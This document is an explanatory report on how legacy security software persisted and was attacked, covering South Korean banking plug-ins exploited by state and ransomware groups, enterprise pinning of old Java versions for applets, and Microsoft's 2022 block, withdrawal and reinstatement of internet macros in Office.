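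People forget what they have installed, so the researchers also checked 48 computers with HoaxEliminator, a Korean tool for removing unwanted programs. They found an average of nine such programs per computer, and 24 on one. The seven programs from the main study made up about four of the nine. At least one program dated from 2022 or earlier on 27 of the computers.

The survey is good evidence that nearly everyone who banks online has encountered this software, but its average of nine programs is less reliable as a national figure. Forty-four of the 48 volunteers were in their twenties, most had responded to a university's notices, and all were willing to install a removal tool, so they may have kept their computers tidier than most people do. Older customers with more bank accounts could well have more of the programs.

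The flaws were hard to repair for the same reason that Internet Explorer kept its old document modes. The researchers told two government security agencies and the industry association in early 2024, and the agencies passed the details to the vendors. Some vendors agreed that the keyboard design was unsafe but said they could not remove it because their customers' existing services relied on it. A proper repair meant changing the program and every bank's web pages together, and the banks were reluctant to alter pages that worked. Vendors also feared that asking banks to make the changes would make their product look bad.

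In many cases, the vendors restricted which websites could call the dangerous function but left the function in place. One vendor's first attempt blocked only the address the researchers had used in their demonstration, which would not have slowed a real attacker. According to the paper's abstract, the vendors patched all 19 flaws, but the paper's detailed table lists several as only mitigated.

Even good fixes reached customers slowly. The researchers compared the versions of one program offered by nine organizations, including banks, insurers, card companies and public services. One insurer's version dated from February 2019, while the newest, offered by a public service, dated from August 2023. New customers of that insurer were therefore installing software with old flaws.

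### Attacks through the bank software

North Korean hackers had exploited flaws in these programs before the study began, and the 2023 attacks prompted it. Citing a newspaper report, Yun and colleagues write that the attackers compromised 61 institutions and over 10 million computers that year. The figure for institutions is plausible, but 10 million is more likely to be the number of computers that had the vulnerable program than the number hacked, since hacking that many would have affected about one South Korean in five.

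*Operation SyncHole*, published by the security company Kaspersky on Securelist, describes a later campaign by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Lazarus broke into at least six South Korean organisations in software, IT, finance, semiconductors and telecommunications, mostly between November 2024 and February 2025. It altered several Korean media sites to redirect selected visitors, including staff at these organisations, to a page it controlled. That page probably exploited Cross EX, a program that lets the banks' security software work in different browsers, and installed a back door.

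Kaspersky could not establish exactly how the attackers exploited Cross EX, but it inferred a flaw because the malware started from Cross EX in the same way at every victim. The infected computers had the latest version, so updating would not have protected them. In the earliest case, the attackers then used Innorix Agent, a file-transfer program that some financial and administrative sites require, to reach other computers on the same network. The makers of both programs have since fixed them.

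South Korean authorities and four security companies disclosed another campaign on 30 July 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit AnySign4PC via Hacked Korean Sites to Install Backdoors Without Prompts* (2026), attackers took over trusted Korean websites and used them to infect visitors who had a vulnerable version of AnySign4PC, a financial security program. Visitors did not have to approve or download anything, so the attack was easier to carry out than the Internet Explorer campaigns of 2024 and 2025, which needed the victim's help.

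*Operation Double Barrel*, a technical analysis by the Korean security company AhnLab, traces the attacks from 2025 through the first half of 2026. The hijacked sites belonged to media, educational, medical and manufacturing organisations. Several used the same web development company, which may be how the attackers got in. AhnLab's summary calls the group state-sponsored but does not name the state. The attackers used the back doors SIGNBT and COPPERHEDGE, which Kaspersky had found in the SyncHole attacks. This suggests, but does not prove, that Lazarus was responsible.

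AhnLab also found that Gunra, a ransomware group that encrypts an organisation's files and steals its data, had exploited the same flaws. The two sets of attackers shared malware, network addresses and the fingerprint of an access key. AhnLab thinks they may have exchanged tools or worked together to a limited extent, but cannot say how they are related. If extortionists as well as spies can use these flaws, the likely victims include any firm with money, and most firms have staff who bank online.

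The banks took no part in these attacks. An employee installed a program that a bank required for paying a bill. Months later, when the employee read the news online, an intruder used the program to get into the employer's network. Neither the bank nor the company that wrote the program had to pay for the damage, just as the invented company did not have to pay for harm to outsiders.

### The 2026 deadline and the reasons for delay

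In October 2025, as part of a security plan across its ministries, the South Korean government announced that it would restrict the programs in stages from 2026. ZDNet Korea's *에버스핀, AI-MTD 기반 '비설치형 보안'으로 금융시장 공략 박차* reports that regulators asked financial firms to submit replacement plans by April and finish replacing the programs by the end of the year. The article draws on an announcement by a company that sells a replacement, but SBS reports the same deadline. The government favours alternatives such as multi-factor authentication, biometrics, and software on the bank's side that looks for unusual transactions. All of these rely on the bank's own systems or on features that phones and browsers already have.

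Financial firms objected that the schedule was too tight. The complaint is partly fair, for the reasons the vendors gave Yun and colleagues. A bank has to rewrite sign-in, transfers and certificate handling for millions of customers, and a mistake could stop payments. But the firms have been free to drop the programs since 2015, which makes their complaint less persuasive.

There is also a security argument for the programs. The 2006 rule followed a real theft, and a bank cannot control the state of its customers' computers. A program on the customer's machine can protect a password there and report a suspicious location. But the anomaly detection that Yun and colleagues tested could be fooled, because the thief it is supposed to catch runs the program on their own computer and can alter its report before it is sent. The researchers did not measure how much theft the programs prevent, so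 their case against the software rests on its flaws and on the attacks that used it. In the survey, 44% of respondents thought the programs were somewhat or very helpful, though most respondents did not understand what the programs do.

Palant and SBS both suspect that banks require these programs mainly to avoid liability. A bank whose customer loses money can answer that it supplied every recommended protection and that the customer must have been careless. SBS says that abroad the bank normally compensates the customer. If they are right about the motive, the case resembles Anderson's account of British cash machines. Palant adds that the programs' makers sell to banks rather than to the people who run the programs, so they compete on features that banks notice. The liability explanation fits the banks' conduct, since they kept requiring the programs after the legal requirement ended in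 2015. But it is an inference about motive, and neither Palant nor SBS gives an example of a bank that avoided paying in this way.

On 31 March 2026, SBS found that six of 18 banks let customers bank online without installing anything, while some regional banks still required five programs. In October, Son Myung-soo, a member of parliament, presented figures showing that nine of 19 banks required installation, as 임 (2026) reports in *은행 보안 프로그램이 해킹 통로*. The two counts may not use the same definition. If they do, the number of banks that require the programs fell from twelve to nine in about seven months, too slowly to meet the deadline.

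Son also said that a recently hacked bank had 22 vulnerabilities on seven servers connected with IPinside, one of the required programs, though nobody has confirmed that they caused the breach. Lee Chan-jin, governor of the Financial Supervisory Service, replied on 22 October that he would discuss improvements with other agencies and the Financial Services Commission, the country's main financial regulator. 임 reports no promise from him that the banks would meet the year-end deadline.

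By then the commission had a more urgent problem, as financial firms had reported 40 breaches at 37 companies between 30 September and 3 November, according to 김, in *AI 공격은 AI로 방어*. On 5 November the commission ordered checks of about 580 firms by the end of December, and its chairman warned that chief executives could be held responsible for serious management failures. The checks concern the firms' own systems. If regulators also applied the chairman's threat to the programs that banks put on customers' computers, it could weaken the liability motive.

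## Java applets in business software

Korean banks each handed out their own copies of security software, so many customers ran old versions without knowing it. Companies that used Java applets often deliberately kept an old version of Java alongside the patched one because an application they needed would not run without the old version.

A Java applet is a program that a web page downloads and runs inside the page. The browser passes it to a plug-in that is part of the Java runtime, the software that runs Java programs on a computer. Most uses of Java revolved around applets when the first version came out in 1996, according to *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (Race, 2025). Race is an engineer at Oracle, which bought Java's creator, Sun Microsystems.

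Unlike an ActiveX control, an applet ran in a sandbox. It could not read files on the computer without the user's permission, and it could connect only to the server it came from. A company could therefore put a full program in a web page with less risk. But attackers kept finding ways out of the sandbox, so the protection depended on running a recent version of Java.

### Accounting screens in a web page

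Oracle E-Business Suite is a set of programs that large organisations use for accounting, purchasing, manufacturing and call centres. Its staff screens use Oracle Forms, an older tool for building data-entry screens. Until 2017, Forms could start only through an applet. Other parts of the suite had their own applets, including a recipe designer for manufacturers and a plan editor for supply chains.

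Harvard's general ledger, accounts payable and accounts receivable all needed the Java plug-in, according to the university's *JRE Plug-In Troubleshooting Guide*. Staff who only claimed expenses did not need it. The finance staff who used these screens all day therefore depended on Java, and the university could not pay its suppliers without their work.

### How an old version stayed in use

In September 2000, Oracle, then still a customer of Sun, asked for a feature that later caused much of the trouble with applets. Its request, recorded in the OpenJDK bug database (OpenJDK, 2000), was that each applet be able to name the exact version of the Java plug-in it needed, and that several versions be able to stay installed side by side. Each release had different bugs, and Oracle's products worked reliably only on particular releases. At the time, the version an applet got could depend on which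 page the user had visited before. Sun made the change in Java 1.4.

Tying an application to one release in this way is called version pinning. Suppose a company's payroll applet specifies Java 6 Update 17. The company installs Update 27 but keeps Update 17 for payroll. A clerk then opens a malicious page whose applet also specifies Update 17, and the plug-in runs it on that version. According to Microsoft's *Alert*, a 2011 blog post, Oracle had fixed 94 flaws since Update 17. Having the patched version on the same computer does not protect the clerk from them. *Alert* reports many in-house business applications that required a specific old release.

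Sun tried to stop applets from running on outdated versions of Java by making every applet, from Java 5 Update 6 on, use the newest version installed. This risked breaking applets that companies could not update immediately, so in the next release Sun let a web page specify an older family of Java, such as 1.4.2, though not a particular release within it. Oracle's *Deploying Java Applets With Family JRE Versions in Java Plug-in* calls this an interim solution but also promises customers that Oracle will not withdraw it without offering an alternative that meets their needs.

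Java 6 Update 10 again let a web page request an exact Java release. Oracle's *Java™ Runtime Environment Version Selection* says the change was meant to solve longstanding problems in companies' use of applets. If an unsigned applet requested an outdated release, the plug-in first asked the user whether to allow it. Microsoft's post omits this warning, which makes the attack sound a little easier than it was. But a clerk who saw the same question from a payroll applet every morning would soon get used to clicking Yes.

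The earlier safeguard also had a flaw. Sun warned in *Security Vulnerability in JDK/JRE Secure Static Versioning* (2008) that applets on Windows Vista could run on an old Java release if someone installed it after a newer one. An administrator would reinstall the old release if an update broke the payroll software.

By October 2008 Oracle had stopped certifying E-Business Suite for specific Java versions and set a minimum version instead, so customers could install later updates without waiting for its tests. Some customers still held updates back. In December 2015 Harvard told its finance users not to install anything above Java 8 Update 66 and told administrators to turn off automatic updates. Staff who also needed an application that ran on an older Java had to disable the newer version in two places and restart the computer, then reverse the steps before using the finance system again.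 This was a mild form of pinning, because Harvard moved its users to newer versions from time to time, but between those moves its computers got no Java fixes unless someone installed them by hand.

### Java on a million company computers

The security company Bit9 (2013) analysed about one million computers at hundreds of companies. The average organisation had more than 50 versions of Java across its machines, and 5% of organisations had more than 100. Java 6 was on 82% of the computers, although public updates for it had ended in April 2013. The most common release, Java 6 Update 20, was on 9% of the computers and had 96 known flaws of the highest severity.

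Bit9 writes that most of the computers had more than one version of Java, but ADTmag's *Older Versions Threaten Java Security; Experts Weigh In* (2013) gives the figure as 42%, with 20% having more than two. According to TechCentral.ie's *Enterprise networks ‘riddled’ with vulnerable Java installations*, 3% of the computers had the newest release, and they belonged to 0.25% of the organisations. TechCentral.ie takes this as a sign that larger organisations were better at updating. But in a sample of hundreds of companies, 0.25% is one or two, so the finding may reflect a single careful firm with about 30,000 computers.

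Bit9 sold software to address this problem, and its sample may not represent companies in general. Bit9 also could not tell deliberate pinning from neglect. Its technology chief, Harry Sverdlove, blamed Oracle's updater, which for years had installed new versions without removing old ones. Jerome Segura of the security company Malwarebytes told ADTmag that some enterprises needed the old versions for backward compatibility. Both explanations are probably right, and they reinforce each other, because an updater that deleted old versions would have broken pinned applications.

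Attackers often targeted Java. Microsoft reported in 2011 that Java accounted for between a third and a half of the exploits it had observed in each of the previous four quarters. Cisco's 2013 annual report put Java's share of web exploits at 87%. These figures count attack attempts, not successful break-ins, but Brian Gorenc, who ran a programme that bought newly found flaws from researchers, told ADTmag that attackers' tools checked which versions of Java a computer had and targeted the old ones.

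### The exception list and the rule set

Oracle responded by restricting which applets could run. From Java 7 Update 51, the plug-in's two highest security settings blocked applets without a signature from a recognised authority. Many in-house applets had no such signature, and sometimes nobody was left who could add one. Oracle gave businesses two ways around the new rules.

The simpler option is the Exception Site List, which users can edit themselves in Java's control panel. Oracle's *How can I configure the Exception Site List?* explains that adding a site's address lets its applets run even if they are unsigned or their certificate has expired. Users still see warnings. The list cannot be used to select a version of Java, so it doesn't help with applets that fail on new releases.

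The Deployment Rule Set, announced in August 2013 for Java 7 Update 40, lets an administrator write a file of rules, sign it and install it on every computer. Each rule identifies applets by their address or by the certificate used to sign them, and determines whether the plug-in runs them, blocks them or treats them normally. The plug-in goes through the rules in order and uses the first that matches. It checks the user's exception list only if no specific rule applies, so the administrator's choice takes priority.

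A rule can also name a version of Java. In the sample from Oracle's *Introducing Deployment Rule Sets* (2013), the payroll site runs on the newest version, an application that doesn't work with Java 7 runs on Java 6, and a last rule blocks everything else. An administrator can specify any secure release of Java 6 or an exact one, such as Update 38. If the named version is missing, the applet doesn't run.

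Rule sets were a clear improvement, because previously any page on the internet could request the vulnerable version. With a final rule that blocks everything else, only applets the company has chosen can use it. But the old version is still installed, and the newest Java 6 a company could get without a support contract dated from April 2013. Oracle's *Deployment Rule Set* cautions that a rule based on an address allows everything on that page, including anything an attacker inserts. To deter abuse, Oracle threatened to blacklist the signing certificate of anyone who published a rule set that allowed everything.

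Rules could also fail. A bug report to OpenJDK describes a company that had pinned an applet to Java 6 Update 38. The rule worked until the company updated its main Java from 7 Update 51 to 7 Update 55. Internet Explorer then reported that the old version was not available, although it was installed. Failures like this give administrators a reason to put off security updates.

### Removal, step by step

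Google started the removal in 2013, when it announced in Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* that Chrome would phase out NPAPI, the interface that connected plug-ins to browsers. It blamed the interface's 1990s design for crashes and security incidents. OpenJDK's *JEP 504* (2024), which proposed deleting the programming interface for writing applets, gives the main dates on the Java side.

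| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Google announces the end of NPAPI in Chrome | |
| April 2015 | Chrome 42 turns plug-ins off by default | 1 year 7 months |
| September 2015 | Chrome 45 removes them for everyone | 5 months |
| January 2016 | Oracle announces that it will deprecate the Java plug-in | 4 months |
| March 2017 | Firefox 52 drops the plug-in for most users | 1 year 2 months |
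| September 2017 | Java 9 deprecates the plug-in and the applet interface | 6 months |
| May 2018 | Support ends for the last Firefox release that runs the plug-in | 8 months |
| September 2018 | Java 11 ships without the plug-in | 4 months |
| September 2021 | Java 17 marks the applet interface for removal | 3 years |
| March 2025 | Java 24 permanently disables the Security Manager, which enforced the sandbox | 3 years 6 months |
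| March 2026 | Java 26 ships without the applet interface | 1 year |
| December 2030 | Paid support for Java 8 is due to end | 4 years 9 months |

Google could point to data showing that the share of Chrome users who launched Java in a month fell from 8.9% in September 2013 to 3.7% in October 2014 (Chromium Blog, *The Final Countdown for NPAPI*, 2014). The share was probably higher at work, which such statistics tend to miss. When Chrome 42 came out, The Register (2015) reported that Google had given companies a policy to turn plug-ins back on while they waited for replacements. Chromium had already said that the policy would end with Chrome 45 in September 2015.

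Mozilla gave organisations longer to use the Java plug-in. The 32-bit edition of its Extended Support Release, a version of Firefox that changes more slowly than the public one, kept the plug-in for 14 months after ordinary Firefox dropped it. The 64-bit edition dropped it at the same time as ordinary Firefox.

Oracle made its January 2016 announcement about the Java plug-in only after the browser makers had acted, and cited their withdrawal of support as the reason. ITPro's *Java plugin will cease to exist by September, Oracle says* was premature, because Java 9 came out a year later than planned and still contained the plug-in, though Oracle by then advised against using it.

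Companies that could not move off applets could stay on Java 8. Oracle had promised to support applets there until March 2019, after which it might remove them at any time, but it was still updating the plug-in as of its April 2026 roadmap. In December 2021, Oracle (2021) still certified the plug-in for E-Business Suite in Internet Explorer 11, the last major browser to run it. Dartmouth had told staff in *Oracle EBS* that the suite dropped applets in March 2019. The university may have confused Java's deadline with the suite's, since Oracle sets different timetables for its own products that depend on Java.

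Oracle also extended paid support for Java 8 as a whole. Its *Java Client Roadmap Update* (2020) moved the end date from March 2025 to at least December 2030, more than 16 years after Java 8's release.

Oracle deleted the applet interface in 2026 after a decade of preparation, by Race's count, that included changes to thousands of tests. The deletion probably did little for security, because by then no current browser could run an applet and new versions of Java had not included the plug-in since 2018. The risk to most people had already fallen when their browsers stopped loading the plug-in.

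### Why the dependence ended

Oracle sold both Java and a business suite that needed applets, so it had good reason to keep the plug-in working. Google had no applet customers to lose, and Chrome users who needed E-Business Suite could open it in another browser. Oracle recommended Internet Explorer, Safari or the slower-updating release of Firefox. These alternatives made it easier for Google to drop the plug-in, but they also let customers keep depending on applets until the other browsers dropped it too.

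Companies also gained an alternative to the plug-in in April 2017, one month after Firefox 52 came out, when Oracle released a version of E-Business Suite's Java screens that used Java Web Start. The user clicks a link in the browser to download a small file, and Java then opens the application in its own window. The same Forms screens worked from Chrome and Edge, and Oracle expected staff to see almost no difference. Companies did not have to rewrite their modified Forms screens or pay for another licence, and some staff could stay on the plug-in while others moved to Web Start. Companies that had written their own applets for the suite had to convert them before they could stop using the plug-in.

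Web Start had shipped with Java since 2001, according to the 2018 edition of Oracle's *Java Client Roadmap Update*. In its 2000 request, Oracle acknowledged that Web Start already solved the version problem, but rejected it because customers had to see Oracle's products as "web applications", inside the browser window. So a workable replacement existed for about 16 years before Oracle used it for the suite. The browser makers' decision gave Oracle a reason to finish the work, and the replacement made that decision bearable for Oracle's customers. Without it, more of them would probably have stayed on Internet Explorer.

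The move left companies dependent on Java 8. Oracle removed Web Start from Java 11 along with the plug-in, but has committed to supporting Web Start on Java 8 through at least December 2030, including for Oracle products that need it (Inside Java, 2020). Oracle certifies E-Business Suite on Windows 11 with Edge, Web Start and Java 8. This is much safer than the plug-in because a page in Edge cannot start Java unless someone opens the downloaded file.

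For new programs, Oracle now recommends jpackage, a tool that builds an ordinary installer and can include a private copy of Java with the application. This is still version pinning, but it avoids the worst side effects because a web page cannot use another program's private copy. However, each supplier then has to ship security fixes for its own copy, and if the supplier of a payroll program closes, that program's copy of Java gets no more fixes.

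## Office macros and the reversal of July 2022

Browser makers had no applet customers to lose when they ended support for Java applets. But Microsoft makes both Office and its macro language, so customers whose macros stop working complain to Microsoft. In 2022 Microsoft began to block macros in files from the internet, withdrew the block after customers objected, and resumed it four weeks later.

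### Programs inside documents

A macro is a small program stored in an Office document, usually written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), a programming language built into Word, Excel and the other Office programs. An accounts clerk might have a macro that opens twelve branch workbooks every Monday, copies their totals into a summary and marks late payments in red. If the job takes two hours by hand, the macro saves her about a hundred hours a year.

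Accounting and finance teams regularly use macros, according to ITPro's *'This is a terrible idea'*. Slashdot's *Microsoft Will Block Office Macros By Default Starting July 27* quotes a TechCrunch report that mentions other departments using them for routine work such as collecting data. The people who make them are often not programmers, because Excel can record a series of clicks and replay it. A commenter on Slashdot's *Microsoft Rolls Back Blocking Office VBA Macros By Default* thinks this is why many people use Excel instead of Google Sheets.

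A macro is a program stored in a document, so a firm that emails a workbook to a client also sends any macros in it. Nobody has to install them, which is convenient but means that they seldom appear on an inventory. The IT department sees only another spreadsheet on a shared drive. In *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Microsoft advises administrators to work with each business unit to identify the macros it uses, which would be unnecessary if IT departments had complete lists.

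Criminals have used macros since the 1990s. Typically, they email a clerk a workbook that looks like an invoice, with a message at the top telling the clerk to click "Enable Content" to see the rest. Clicking it runs a macro that downloads malware, which can then reach whatever the clerk can reach on the company's network.

### An optional block from 2016

Microsoft gave administrators a way to stop this in March 2016. In *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection*, it reported that 98% of the threats to Office found by its protection service for companies used macros. The new policy blocked macros in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from the internet, including attachments from outside the organisation, but not in files from the organisation's own cloud storage.

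Microsoft's post describes an employee who receives a malicious Word document. The file opens in Protected View, a read-only mode that keeps macros from running, but he follows instructions in the text to leave that mode. Without the policy, he would then see the Enable Content button, and someone who had already followed one instruction would probably follow the next. With the policy, he sees a notice that his administrator has blocked the macro, and he cannot turn it on from inside the document.

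Microsoft said the most common request it received about the policy was to add it to the previous version of Office, Office 2013, and it did so that September. Microsoft's *Block suspicious macros in Office on Windows 10 S* explains that Office also blocked these macros by default on Windows 10 S, a restricted edition of Windows. Almost everywhere else, the policy had no effect until an administrator turned it on.

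Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 firms have someone who changes Office's security settings. If the macro block is optional, it protects at most 100 firms. If it is on by default, it protects at least 900, even if the other 100 all turn it off.

One of Microsoft's engineering directors said in 2022 that many customers had followed its recommendation and turned the policy on. But in January 2022, nearly six years after Microsoft introduced the policy, malicious Office files still made up 31% of the malware downloads that the security company Netskope blocked. Enough companies had not acted that attackers could ignore those that had. Small companies were also at a disadvantage because, according to Microsoft's guide, these policies work only in the enterprise edition of its Office subscription, not in the cheaper business edition.

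### The mark and the new default

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would block VBA macros in files from the internet by default in Access, Excel, PowerPoint, Visio and Word on Windows. Users who opened such a file would see a warning with a "Learn More" button and no button to run the macro. The change applied first to subscription versions of Office. Microsoft planned to extend it to older versions but gave no date.

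The block depends on a label called the Mark of the Web. When someone downloads a workbook or saves an attachment from outside the company, Windows usually adds the label to the file. The label contains a number for the zone the file came from: 1 means the company's own network, 2 a site that the company trusts, and 3 the internet. Office allows macros if the number is 2 and blocks them by default if it is 3. Files on drives in the older FAT32 format have no label because the format cannot store it.

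Customers could not always predict which files would get the mark. In a comment under Microsoft's announcement, one wrote that an attachment from a colleague normally arrived without the mark, but got it if he forwarded the message out of the company and back in. He said that for some of his colleagues, even internal attachments had the mark. Microsoft staff replied that Outlook might be using extra settings to tell internal mail from external, and promised to check.

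Before applying the new default to a marked file, Office checks, in order, whether the file is in a folder the computer trusts, whether a trusted publisher has signed it, and whether the administrator has set a policy. If the user had clicked Enable Content for that file before the change, the macro still runs. Microsoft therefore left businesses several ways to keep their macros working.

| Way round the block | What someone has to do | What else it may let in |
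|---|---|---|
| Unblock | Tick a box in the file's properties | A malicious file, if an attacker talks the user through it |
| Trusted location | Name a folder whose files Office should trust | Any macro that anyone saves in that folder |
| Signed macros | The author signs the macro, and the recipient installs the author's certificate | Every macro signed with that certificate |
| Trusted site | Add a file server or cloud storage address to a Windows list | Any macro that someone with access uploads there |
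| Group policy | Turn the block off for some or all staff | Any macro whose reader clicks Enable Content |

Microsoft recommends signed macros because the signature identifies the author and shows whether anyone has changed the code. But a trusted certificate applies across Windows, so it can affect programs other than Office. A trusted site likewise gets extra permissions unrelated to Office. Signing also doesn't work for Excel add-ins that have the Mark of the Web.

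A trusted location is less work, and users can create their own unless a policy prevents it, according to Microsoft's *Trusted Locations for Office files*. Wolfe (2022), who writes about programming in Microsoft Access, suspected in *Timeline for VBA Macros Blocked by Default in Microsoft Office* that many people would trust their Downloads folder. That would make them less safe than before, because macros in anything they downloaded would run without even the old warning. Wolfe expected Microsoft to forbid trusting that folder within a year.

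Microsoft advises against turning the block off permanently by policy. It suggests turning it off temporarily while a company tests its files, but sets no time limit.

### The withdrawal and return of the block

Microsoft began the rollout on 12 April 2022 with customers who test early releases. In June it reached the Current Channel, the version of subscription Office that gets new features first. On 17 June Microsoft (2022) reminded administrators of the change and said that the Current Channel rollout would soon be complete. HKCERT's *Microsoft says decision to unblock Office macros is temporary* says that the block went live for all customers in June, but The Verge, as quoted in APH Networks' *Microsoft rolls back blocking Office VBA macros by default*, describes it as still in testing. Microsoft's reminder suggests that the block had reached some Current Channel customers but not all.

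The Verge reports that Microsoft removed the block on 30 June. That day, the owner of a software business wrote on Microsoft's forum that he was "hugely concerned" about the block's effect on his clients. Angela Robertson, a Microsoft product manager, replied on 1 July that she had passed his comments to the team (akountourides, 2022, *The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!*). If The Verge has the date right, his post probably came too late to influence the decision, and Robertson's reply did not mention that Microsoft had already made it.

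Microsoft did not tell customers about the withdrawal until one of them noticed. Vince Hardwick was preparing a presentation on his company's macro toolkit and wanted to show the new warning. In his account, quoted in ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking*, he opened an unsigned workbook that still had the mark and was not in a trusted location, and Office offered him the old Enable Content button. On 6 July he asked under the February announcement whether Microsoft had withdrawn the change. According to No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022), Robertson confirmed that "a rollback has started", based on feedback, and apologised for the lack of notice.

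Microsoft notified administrators of the withdrawal on 7 July. In the notice, it promised another update when it was ready to release the block again, but did not describe the withdrawal as temporary. After a day of criticism, Microsoft added on 8 July that it was "fully committed to making the default change for all users". A spokesperson told The Hacker News (2022) that the company was making changes to improve usability.

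On 20 July Microsoft announced that it was resuming the rollout, and a week later the block began to reach the Current Channel again. Companies on slower update schedules got it on 11 October 2022 or 10 January 2023. Microsoft extended the block to Publisher, its page-layout program, in February 2023, and to Project, its planning program, in August 2024.

### The complaints and what Microsoft changed

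Microsoft did not say which customers had complained or what had gone wrong. Thurrott's *Yes, Microsoft Will Still Block VBA Macros by Default* presumes that the feedback came from corporate customers. But companies on Microsoft's slower schedules had not yet received the block, and companies that had already set the policy, on or off, were exempt. Many large customers probably complained privately after testing, but the public complaints come largely from small firms whose product is a workbook.

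One firm commented under the announcement that its "entire business is creating reports for clients in Excel" and that clients contacted it about the block every day. Another, which sold a financial model, had bought a signing certificate so that its clients' IT teams would trust the file. Both comments appear to date from after the block returned, so Microsoft's changes in July had not solved the problem.

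A supplier with 200 clients can sign its macros once, but each client has to agree to install the certificate before the signature helps. Some of those clients have no IT department to install it. An insurer with an old claims screen can add the screen to its own site list, whereas this supplier depends on settings that other companies control.

The official workarounds failed for other people. AskWoody's *Dear Microsoft don't give up on this please* describes users who ticked the Unblock box and added their network drive to the trusted locations, but still could not run their macros. Microsoft now explains in its guide that the box has no effect on a file on a shared drive that Windows treats as part of the internet. Windows can treat a company's own server this way if staff open it by its numeric address rather than its name.

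Security researchers objected to the withdrawal. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told ITPro that she had lost count of the campaigns that used macros to install malware on civil society groups' computers. Shane Huntley, who led Google's Threat Analysis Group, wrote that blocking macros "would do infinitely more" to defend people than publishing research on attackers.

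The researchers also objected to making the protection optional again. In Dark Reading's *Microsoft Reverses Course on Blocking Office Macros by Default* (2022), Ray Canzanese of Netskope said that Microsoft had apparently put a vocal minority's convenience ahead of everyone's security. Ian McShane of the security company Arctic Wolf thought Microsoft should have kept the block on and let companies that needed macros turn it off by policy. That would have worked well for large companies, but not for a small firm on the business edition, which would have had to unblock files one at a time or set up trusted folders on each computer.

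The business edition also weakens Microsoft's defence of the withdrawal. The company pointed out that customers could still block internet macros through group policy, whatever the default, but according to its own guide, this option was not available in the business edition. The customers who did have it were the most likely to have an administrator who had already used it.

Some of the customers who had adapted to the block were angry too. Hardwick's company had paid for a certificate and spent time preparing its clients, and he told Microsoft that an unannounced reversal was "very poor product management". When a vendor abandons a deadline, the companies that met it have less reason to prepare for the next one.

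When Microsoft resumed blocking macros, it had changed the instructions but not the block itself. It said it had clarified how to handle files on network drives and on SharePoint, its system for sharing documents within a company. Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* counted about a thousand new words, mostly in a table of ways to get past the block. Office Watch considered the suspension an overreaction, which seems fair. Microsoft could have published the table while the block stayed on, or included it in February, since customers had already relied on shared drives and SharePoint for years. The pause was short, though, and a company whose own files had stopped opening could not have known that a fix was three weeks away.

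### How attackers responded

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the email security company Proofpoint, reports that use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022 in the attack campaigns its researchers analysed. According to Proofpoint counts published by Computer Weekly, campaigns with VBA macros fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June.

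Attackers turned to other file types. Campaigns using either container files or Windows shortcut (LNK) files rose by nearly 175%. Container files hold other files inside them, and include RAR archives and ISO files, which are copies of whole discs. Use of ISO files alone rose by more than 150%. Campaigns using LNK files rose by 1,675%, presumably from a low starting point. At least ten of the groups that Proofpoint tracks began using LNK files after February 2022.

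Containers helped attackers avoid the mark. If an attacker emails a malicious workbook inside an ISO file, Windows marks the ISO file when the victim downloads it but, according to Proofpoint, does not mark the workbook. Office then treats the workbook as a local file and shows the old Enable Content button. The container can also hold a shortcut that starts a malicious program when the victim clicks it, so no macro is needed. The Internet Explorer attacks of 2024 also began with shortcuts disguised as books.

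Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre described the same shift in its *TTP Advisory* of 20 June 2022 and attributed it to Microsoft's changes. The centre also warned about emails that continue a victim's real conversation, and web page attachments that assemble a malicious file on the victim's computer. Wixey, writing for the security company Sophos, reports in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* that detections of common Office formats fell as attackers tried obscure archive types such as ARJ and LZH.

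Duo's *Microsoft rolls back strategy to block Office macros by default* reports a similar decline in Netskope's data, where Office files fell from 35% of all malware in mid-2021 to less than 15% from February 2022 onward, and were under 10% for most of that period. The number of malicious Office files probably fell too, because other malware would have had to grow almost fivefold to reduce their share from 35% to 10% by itself.

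These figures do not directly measure how well the block worked. Proofpoint's data end in June 2022, when most companies did not yet have the block. Much of the decline must therefore have come from attackers who expected the block and switched methods early, or from the separate restriction on older Excel macros that Microsoft had introduced that winter. Proofpoint also warns that one large group can distort its counts. The group behind the Emotet malware caused a spike in older Excel macros in March, and its activity dropped in April. Proofpoint counts campaigns, not victims, so its data don't show whether fewer people lost money or files.

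The figures do show that attackers took the announcement seriously. Canzanese and Sherrod DeGrippo, Proofpoint's head of threat research, both predicted that attackers would return to macros during the withdrawal. DeGrippo had reason to expect this, since macros had worked for years, but Proofpoint's count stops too early to test her prediction or to show how common macro attacks are in 2026.

The block is only as reliable as the Mark of the Web, and attackers were still finding ways around the mark four years later. In 2026 Microsoft fixed a Windows Shell flaw that attackers had already begun using to bypass it. Even at a company that blocks macros, Office treats a malicious workbook without the mark like the clerk's own.

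### The older Excel macros and a later pause

Excel also has an older kind of macro, which Microsoft introduced in 1992 with Excel 4.0. Users put the commands into the cells of a spreadsheet. Attackers still used these macros three decades later, as ThreatDown's *Microsoft is now disabling Excel 4.0 macros by default* describes.

In July 2021 Microsoft added a setting to restrict Excel 4.0 macros. It told customers in October that it would turn them off by default, and announced in January 2022 that it had done so. The new default was stricter than the VBA block because it applied to all Excel 4.0 macros, not only those in files from the internet. Companies on the slowest update schedule were due to get it in July 2022. Users and administrators could turn the macros back on, as they later could with ActiveX controls in Office. Administrators could also use a separate policy to prevent Excel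 from running any Excel 4.0 macros.

Microsoft did not withdraw this change, although it had offered the setting for only about six months before making it the default. The most likely reason is that fewer businesses depended on these macros, because most people had been writing new ones in VBA since the 1990s. The optional period may also have helped, because it let companies that still used them find out what would break. But VBA users had been able to test an optional block since 2016, and many were still unprepared in 2022, because a trial period helps only companies that know they need to test.

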